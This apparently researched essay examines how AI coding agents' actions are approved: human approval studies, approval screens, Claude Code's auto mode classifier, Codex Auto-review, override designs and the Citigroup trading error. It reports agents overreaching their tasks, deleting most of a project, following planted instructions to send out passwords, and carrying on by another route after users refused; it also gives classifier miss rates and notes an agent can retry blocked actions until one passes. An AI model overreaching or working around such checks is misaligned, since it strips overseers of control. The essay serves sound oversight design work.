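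The people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with the model's help blocked 53.9%. The rule-writers, together with their rules, blocked only about 40%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model's help, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone late in the study. Among the 94 people from the initial randomized sample, the gap between rule-writing and per-action approval was similar, at 25 points.

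The rules gave so little protection mainly because most of them postponed the decision, and participants then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants. They approved 133 of those (66.8%), whereas the people who were asked to approve every action let through only 40.3%. Had the rule-writers also approved 40.3% of the cases sent back to them, their group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly as much as the other group.

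It is unclear why they approved so much more. People who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it, so those who still saw them were probably more permissive to begin with. This can explain the high approval rate at the prompts, but not the low share blocked overall, because the "never" rules count towards that share. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data cannot show whether it did.

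People were also reluctant to commit to a firm rule in advance. Every proposal to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate action. Yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask", though they could not have known when they set the rule that every such proposal would be overreach. Before the task, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" and later saw a prompt for a matching action, and in 24 of these they approved it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is not good evidence of being protected.

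The study, however, measured whether people kept an agent to its task, which is a different skill from recognizing a dangerous command, such as one that would wipe a disk. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an overreach that many of them may have welcomed. No real money or messages were at stake either.

### What the approval screen shows

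A person can read every word of a request and still lack the facts needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but a normal prompt doesn't show that the contents came from the raw invoices.

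The study compared four approval screens using 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
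| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, but would not label this a violation. The person still has to compare that description with the original instruction, which appears on the same screen, and can open the events the description is based on.

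Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around the action's consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no effect. Hossain and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis and call it exploratory. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the organized screen.

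Better screens take more time. A supervisor would spend about 16 minutes on sixty requests with the short descriptions and 33 minutes with the organized screen. People using the fuller screens also refused more of the legitimate requests. If a summary of consequences is wrong, automation bias may lead people to accept it. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they notice.

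People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, 45% of the malicious requests on the plainest of the four screens, and 59.6% of the overreach in Yan's study when they were asked to approve each action. These rates are only loosely comparable because the actions differed. But Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in the middle of other work, while the other participants only reviewed requests and saw bad ones frequently. Most people who approve actions at work are in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

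### Why people approve what they should refuse

People may miss dangerous actions for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. They may receive too many requests, have too little information about each one, or have no practical way to refuse. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found signs of the first two when they analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid the prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a real decision. Some cases involved both. These counts show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails because people mostly report things that go wrong.

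#### Too many requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and people probably review less carefully than they say.

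Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily improve their decisions. In Yan's study, people who had the model's help saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and 7 of the 10 concerned overreach. They approved 46.1% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who saw all 18 prompts. The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter, so a reduction from hundreds of prompts to ten might have a larger effect. Anthropic's experiment does not settle this, because it compared people against a classifier and did not test people who received fewer prompts.

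*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends asking people for approval only at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and asking less often as an agent proves reliable. The evidence of reliability must come from something other than the approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long series of approvals may reflect habit or a deadline, so a system that treats them as a preference could give an agent more freedom because its user was tired. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals, but tested neither measure.

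#### Too little information

Agents often ask people to approve a command without showing what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. They also reproduce a prompt in which the agent Codex shows the user a dense shell script for replacing one word in a file.

The remedy is to show the effect of the action and how it relates to what the user asked for. Hossain and colleagues tested this, and their results support it, at least for volunteers who expect bad requests and have time to read. But more information does not help people who skip it, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. A screen that takes half a minute to read is practical only if it appears rarely, so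 a company that improves its approval screens will probably also have to send fewer requests.

#### No practical way to refuse

Even a person who reads and understands a request may approve it because refusing would delay or stop the work. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Deadlines can also keep people from reading requests at all. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he would not read anything with three hours left to deliver something.

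A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. Another practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Users often want an agent to look for a permitted alternative, but a person who refuses one command may mean to rule out the whole approach, and a "deny" button gives them no way to indicate which they mean. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users choose between refusing the command and refusing the approach.

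Another remedy is to make actions reversible, so that people can reject them after seeing the results. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can work without stopping for approval of each command, and the user can see which files it changed and discard the changes. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

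In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and needed the user less. The mechanism works, but somebody still has to notice the harm in the final review, perhaps with a deadline approaching. Remedies for the lack of a practical way to refuse have less experimental evidence than remedies for the other two explanations.

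### Does an unread click count as a decision?

A person who approves a request without reading it still exercises authority in a narrow sense, because they have the right and the technical power to release the action, and it goes ahead. Similarly, a signature on an unread contract can bind the signer. This view is reasonable when someone runs an agent on their own computer and risks only their own files.

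Approving without checking is less reasonable when the approver is supposed to protect someone else. The shop in our refund example asks a supervisor to review a $250 refund because it wants a judgement separate from the agent's. If she clicks without opening the order, the agent has in effect decided the refund, but the shop's records will still show that a person did.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval at runtime as of April 2026. They argue that people remain indispensable because only the user knows what the user wants. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out which files are precious and which risks are acceptable, and no model can recover facts that nobody gave it. This is a good argument for consulting the user, but a user who approves a request without reading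 it contributes none of that knowledge. Wang and colleagues also treat the popularity of human approval among product makers as evidence that it works. This argument is weaker, because a feature can be common without being effective, and Anthropic has since made its classifier the default for many of its users.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a company, not its reviewer, remains responsible when the reviewer goes through 300 proposals a day and approves an agent's decisions to freeze customers' accounts. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company to put human oversight in place, and the GDPR holds the company accountable for personal data. The paper uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose position in a process leads them to take the blame for a failure they had neither the information nor the authority to prevent.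 On this view, the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the company designed its oversight badly.

This seems right about the company, but it does not excuse every approver. A supervisor who gets five requests a day, sees the order and the photographs on one screen, and can refuse without trouble is responsible if she approves without looking. Someone who has to get through hundreds of unclear requests before the end of a shift is in a different position, although the log records the same click for both.

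A company can test whether its approvers catch dangerous actions by adding a few requests it knows are harmful, with safeguards so that they can never run, and counting how many the approvers refuse. If the approvers miss most of these requests, the company should treat the actions they approve as if nobody had checked them, and limit what the agent can do accordingly.

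## Can a model approve actions in a person's place?

The classifier that blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers is part of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on one plan. By December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code.

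### One tool call through auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an agent whose user had asked it to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Programmers keep branches on their own computers and on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching their names to a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. With auto mode on, the command would go through these steps:

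1. Claude Code compares the command with fixed rules, which allow, refuse or ask about particular commands. Some rules come with the product, and others come from the user or the user's company. No rule matches this command.
2. Claude Code tests whether the command only reads information or edits files in the project folder. Most such actions go ahead without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can inspect and undo an edit later. The deletion does neither, so it goes to the classifier.
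3. The classifier runs as a fast filter. It answers yes or no to blocking, without writing out any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it let the deletion through here, the command would run immediately.
4. Because the filter flags the deletion, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. It blocks the deletion, because the request was vague, the action is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

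While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends users' broad rules, such as permission to run any Python code, because these rules would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one particular test, still apply.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

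Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent about to delete the branches might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier, and a classifier that received that sentence might approve the deletion because of it.

Planted instructions reach an agent mainly through tool results. For example, a file may contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address. The agent may obey, but the classifier never receives the file. It receives only a command the user did not request, to send passwords to an outside address. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

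Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of overreaching actions when the explanations and tool results were included. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because its input did not include the request.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so every delegated task would look as if the user had authorized it. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

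Hiding the agent's explanations does not make the classifier fully independent, because both are Claude models and may have acquired the same blind spots in training. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models as code reviewers, warns that language models can favour outputs like their own.

The classifier also lacks facts that the agent has. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a command that normally deletes temporary files left over from building a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in their example the command would delete the source code and the project's history. If the agent wrote that file during the session, the classifier can find its text in an earlier tool call. If the file was already there, the classifier receives the same command whether it would delete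 temporary files or the source code and history.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it. It saves the state of the closed environment where the agent works, runs the command there, and gives a model a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and restores the saved state if not. On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked about 1% of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

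Wu and colleagues built this test themselves and ran each task once. They included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result does not measure the product Anthropic ships. The method is also limited to actions that software can undo. Caper works with the network switched off, and it could not test a refund by actually issuing one.

### What happens after a denial

The agent can continue its task after a denial. It receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In the branch example, it might delete only the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove. A mistaken block therefore usually requires only one retry, whereas ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical.

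The user can also reply that the action is allowed. The classifier should accept this only if the message names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites the history of a branch on the server, so the user has to name the branch and not just say "You can force-push". The permission covers one action unless the user says it applies to later ones too.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Anthropic describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

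Some runs, such as a job that a company schedules overnight, have nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the December documentation, the agent instead keeps working after an action is blocked. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false positives, but it also removes a backstop when no person is there to step in. An agent following planted instructions can keep trying variations of a blocked action until the classifier lets one through.

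Auto mode fails closed in other cases. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code refuses the action. It also has a fixed rule for commands it recognizes as deleting an especially important folder, such as the user's home directory, and by default these commands do not go to the classifier. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

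### Hard denies

In auto mode, some actions stay blocked even if the user explicitly consents. Anthropic calls these blocks hard denies. Its built-in example is data exfiltration (sending code or secrets to an outside destination that nobody has marked as trusted). The user can still go ahead by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

Other blocks are soft denies, which an exception in the settings or a specific request from the user can clear. Companies can add rules of both kinds. Employees cannot remove their company's soft denies, but they can add exceptions that override them, so a company cannot rely on a soft deny as a firm limit.

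A hard deny still depends on the classifier's judgement, because the rules are written in ordinary language and the classifier has to recognize that an action falls under one. If it mistakes an outside server for an internal one, it won't apply the rule against exfiltration. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the company's central settings, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

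### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions let through | Artificial leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% (850 of 10,000) | 6.6% (3 or 4 of 52) | 1.8% (18 of 1,000) |
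| Both stages | 0.4% (40 of 10,000) | 17% (about 9 of 52) | 5.7% (57 of 1,000) |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions the fast filter has flagged, so it can clear flags but not add them. This reduces false positives but can increase false negatives. Anthropic accepted missing about five more of the 52 overreaching actions to avoid 810 interruptions among the 10,000 ordinary calls.

Even so, most of the actions that auto mode blocks may be harmless. If 10 in every 10,000 tool calls were overreaching, the classifier would, at these rates, stop about 8 of them and block 40 harmless calls. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure does not show how many of the denials were correct.

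The 17% is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases. A standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic says it tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

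A careful human reviewer might do better than Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic says the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request, and is meant for people who would otherwise switch the checks off. Anthropic still recommends human review for important production systems.

#### Evidence from real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic added a comparison from real use. A model graded sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

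These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which are a selected sample. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. They would then mean about 6 harmful sessions with manual approval and 7 in auto mode. Anthropic does not give the numbers needed to rule this out. The sample also covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

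Users also choose their mode, and may choose manual approval when more is at stake. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when he works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however carefully users review each action. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but does not establish that it is.

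Anthropic also gave the safety company Apollo Research two weeks to attack the classifier, and then strengthened it against the attacks that had worked. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These included attacks Anthropic had studied and others it had never had access to. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

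### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed area where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands. Auto-review is also a Codex agent, but it only decides whether to approve requests to act outside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

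OpenAI's reason for using a separate reviewer also applies to auto mode. OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval requests as obstacles. A reviewer with no task to finish is under less of this pressure.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how the feature worked in May 2026, and several details differ from auto mode.

| | Auto mode (December 2026) | Auto-review (May 2026) |
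|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other limits |
| What it reads | The user's messages, the project's instructions and tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| After repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

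Auto-review can use tool results to trace where a command came from, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. But it also reads the material that Anthropic removes to prevent manipulation. Trębacz and colleagues report that both people and AI systems misled it into approving commands during testing, though they do not say whether the extra material was the cause.

Auto-review blocked 90.3% of a set of artificial overreaching actions. Auto mode blocked 83% of Anthropic's real ones, but these rates do not show which is better because the actions were different. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it rarely interrupts people. However, this approval rate is weak evidence of safety if those users had approved almost everything.

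Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. Each of three Claude models in auto mode resisted all 720 attempts, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference comes mainly from the agents, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without an approver, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 19.03% with unrestricted access to 5.83% with Auto-review, so the approver and the sandbox together seem to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

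According to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before these results came out in August, so the current version may perform differently.

### Should the same action always get the same answer?

Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. An auditor can then verify the log by recalculating the result from the recorded inputs and confirming that the system followed its policy. The auditor could not do this if the same steps could pass on one run and fail on the next.

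Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". By expressivity they mean roughly the ability to apply standards that no fixed pattern can capture, such as whether the user asked for an action.

Fixed patterns can miss equivalent commands, as an example in Anthropic's documentation shows. A company can have Claude Code ask a person about every command that begins with "git push", which sends code to the shared server. The rule does not match "git -C" followed by a folder name and "push", which can do the same thing. An auditor could reproduce this result every time, but it would still be wrong. More patterns would help, but matching patterns in the delete command cannot establish whether the user wanted those branches deleted.

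The case against model approvers is stronger when an agent can try again. If each attempt at an overreaching action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the 17% is an average over different actions, and the classifier may give the same answer whenever it reviews the same action. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to submit identical actions many times to find out, and their published error rates do not include such a test. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, twenty repeats with Claude Opus showed only that its verdict changes less than about 16% of the time.

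Engineers can reduce this variation by keeping the model's version and settings fixed, but an auditor would later need access to the same version. Between March and December 2026, Anthropic changed auto mode's default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. Even if an auditor reproduced the model's answer exactly, that would not show the answer was right.

People, like models, can give different answers to the same request. A supervisor may refuse a refund in the morning and approve the same one at the end of a long shift. Kaptein and colleagues' check for a missing approval still relies on a person's answer, and their footnote allows a model's verdict to become a step in the agent's path too. The auditor can verify that the system required an approval and can read the verdict, but cannot recalculate the verdict.

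Separating the approval rule from the approver removes much of the disagreement. It is reasonable to require determinism in the rule that sets which actions need approval and from whom. Requiring it of the approver would exclude people as well as models. But a rule that requires a model's approval guarantees only that the model approved, so the worst actions need limits that do not depend on anyone's judgement.

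Companies already combine fixed limits with a model's judgment. Claude Code has a fixed rule for deleting important folders, and Codex has a sandbox. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use their settings to block the most dangerous commands and let the classifier judge the rest.

### Has the check taken over the decision?

The shop in the refund example kept its check separate from the rule that acted on the finding. Auto mode uses a classifier separate from the agent to approve commands, but that classifier combines the check with much of the authority to act. It assesses what a command would do and whether the user authorized it, and its answer releases or blocks the command. Since it returns no score, a risk manager has no threshold to adjust.

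Some of the separation remains because the company can write rules about what to block, and ordinary software, not the model, holds the command and counts the denials. But the model interprets both the rules and the facts, so after a bad approval it can be hard to tell whether the model misunderstood the command or misapplied the rule.

In the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier was mostly right about the danger and wrong about the consent, which suggests that dividing the work further could help. A model could report what the action would do and, separately, which of the user's words authorize it. A fixed rule would then determine the outcome. For an irreversible action, the rule could require the user to have named the exact target, and otherwise send the question to a person.

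The model might still misread the user's words, but engineers could measure and correct that error separately, and the company could tighten the rule without changing the model. Hard denies already do part of this, since they apply regardless of consent. Applying the rule to every irreversible action would probably mean asking the user more questions, which auto mode exists largely to avoid.

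## How should a human override work?

An approver can be wrong, whether it is a rule, a model or a person, so someone needs a way to replace the outcome. "Override" covers at least five different powers, and a person may have one without the others. In the refund example, they look like this:

- Releasing a blocked action: the gate blocks an $80 refund to a regular customer, and the supervisor pays it anyway.
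- Stopping an allowed action: the agent is working through 300 small refunds that all passed the check. The supervisor notices that they go to the same bank account and halts them.
- Taking over: the supervisor removes the agent from a complaint and deals with the customer herself.
- Reversing a completed action: the morning after a refund, she asks the payment service to get the money back.
- Changing the rule: she raises the agent's limit from $100 to $150.

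Changing the refund limit should normally take more authority than releasing one refund, because a new limit affects every later refund. But if a supervisor has to wait two days for permission to release one refund, she may find it easier to raise the limit for everyone. Reversal is the least dependable of the five, because it often needs the cooperation of someone outside the company, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed.

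### Five authority modes for robots

*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the robot framework from April 2026, lets an organization choose among five authority modes. The modes set what a person can do and when, for example while a robot is fetching a glass from a workbench it shares with people.

| Mode | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Approval-required | Confirm the task before the robot starts |
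| Approval-on-escalation | Confirm only if the system finds the situation high-risk, for example because someone is standing at the bench |
| Interrupt-enabled | Pause or stop the robot at any time |
| Takeover-enabled | Control the robot directly |
| Review-only | Inspect what the robot did afterwards |

Only the interrupt and takeover modes let a person override the system in the sense used here. The two approval modes make her part of the planned process, and a person who can only review an action has no power over it. An organization may well want several modes at once, because someone who approved a task at the start may still need to stop it halfway.

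None of the modes is designed for releasing a blocked action. The paper proves that no request from the agent reaches the robot unless the policy check has allowed it or modified it to fit the rules. If the check wrongly denies a request, a person would have to change the policy or do the job another way. This is a strong guarantee against careless releases, but it makes every false positive more disruptive.

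A person can interrupt a robot only after someone or something has noticed a problem. In the paper's simulations, a software monitor detected 61.3% of the violations that arose while the robot was working. The researchers had set the monitor's sensitivity at 60% on average, so this result is not evidence about real robots. The paper's formula for detection over repeated readings is more useful. If each reading independently has a probability s of catching a violation, the chance of catching it within k readings is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.3, the chance within three readings is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the robot keeps moving while the monitor takes them.

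### Who may override, and on what terms

GitHub, which hosts software projects, documents in detail its terms for overriding a block. Its push protection feature scans code that developers upload ("push") and blocks the upload if it finds a secret, such as a password or an access key.

GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations* explains that, by default, anyone who can write to a project can bypass the block by choosing one of three reasons. GitHub opens an alert if the developer chooses "I'll fix it later", but creates an alert that is already closed if the developer chooses "It's used in tests" or "It's a false positive". Asking for a reason makes the developer think for a moment and produces data, but the answer also determines whether anyone is likely to follow up, so a developer who wants no reminder has an incentive to call a real password a false positive.

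Organizations can restrict bypasses of push protection with delegated bypass, which requires most developers to get a second person's consent. GitHub's *Secret scanning's delegated bypass controls for push protection (public beta)* describes the feature as a way to reduce bypasses in organizations where staff often commit live secrets.

GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection* lists organization owners, security managers and anyone the organization adds as people who can bypass the block alone. Everyone else has to ask for permission. This protects against a junior developer's mistake but not an owner's, and an owner's account may have access to more valuable secrets.

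An override can be limited to specific actions. Under GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection*, approval lets the developer push the commit (a saved set of changes) that contains the secret, but does not switch off the protection for the developer's later work.

Time limits on an override prevent someone from using an old permission after the circumstances have changed. Reviewers have seven days to answer a request before it expires. According to GitHub, a developer who bypasses the block without a reviewer has three hours to repeat the upload from the command line, and must start again if that time runs out.

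GitHub gives reviewers the developer's name, the project, the commit, the time, the file and sometimes the branch. Reviewers cannot tell from these details whether a key opens an empty test account or a customer database. The UK environment department, Defra, has its developers send reviewers a link to the request and a brief reason for bypassing the protection. Since December 2024, GitHub has also let reviewers attach a comment to their decision, which goes to the developer and into the audit log (GitHub, 2024).

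Two options in the system remove the person. An organization can let software approve requests, which makes the result an automatic exception rather than a human override. It can also exempt an account from push protection, which GitHub recommends only for trusted automation such as migration bots. An exemption makes sense for a bot that copies old code, but it would be a poor choice for an AI coding agent, even one that runs under an automated account, because the agent writes new code that nobody has seen.

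Requiring a second person to approve every override would be slow, and that person may approve out of habit. A second approver is most worthwhile when the action is irreversible or the person asking has something to gain. Leaking a key is partly reversible, since the owner can replace the key but nobody can recall the copies.

### Emergency access with later review

Sometimes waiting for a second person does more harm than a bad override. If a check blocks the repair that would end an outage at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty may have nobody to ask. Emergency access lets her override the block immediately, and someone else reviews the decision afterwards. The break-glass method that Brucker and Petritsch described for hospitals works this way.

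An engineer declares an emergency and gives a reason. The system grants her the specific rights she needs for a short time, notifies someone else and records her actions in more detail than usual. The rights end automatically when the time runs out. A reviewer who was not involved then decides whether there was an emergency and whether the engineer did only what it required.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Requesting Temporary Bypass Permissions* describes a more cautious arrangement. Developers who need to get critical changes past a code-scanning policy open a request naming the project, the changes and the reason. They must get this temporary permission before they can bypass the policy, so the procedure works only if someone is available to answer the request.

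Emergency access depends heavily on the later review, because without it the engineer has a permanent way around the check. GitHub's "I'll fix it later" option has the same weakness, since the alert stays open but the secret is already in the project. A company can count how many emergency overrides its reviewers judge to have been for real emergencies. If most were for routine work, people are probably using emergency access because the ordinary route is too slow, and punishing them won't make that route faster.

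Later review also cannot repair an irreversible action. It deters misuse by staff who expect to answer for what they did, but it does little against a stolen account or an honest mistake. A company might therefore allow emergency access to restart a service or read a record, but not to delete backups.

### The Citigroup error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer sent $196 billion of mistaken orders past soft blocks. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

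The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a basket (a group of orders handled together) worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the value in one field. A data feed was down, so the software had multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields displayed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

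At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator that oversees the soundness of large banks. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

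| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Released past the soft blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

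The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. No hard block applied to the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire basket.

The soft blocks included a warning for baskets worth more than $100 million, which should have been a useful sign of a mistake because the intended sale was only $58 million. But the market data was missing, so the system displayed only a message that the value could not be found, on one line among 711.

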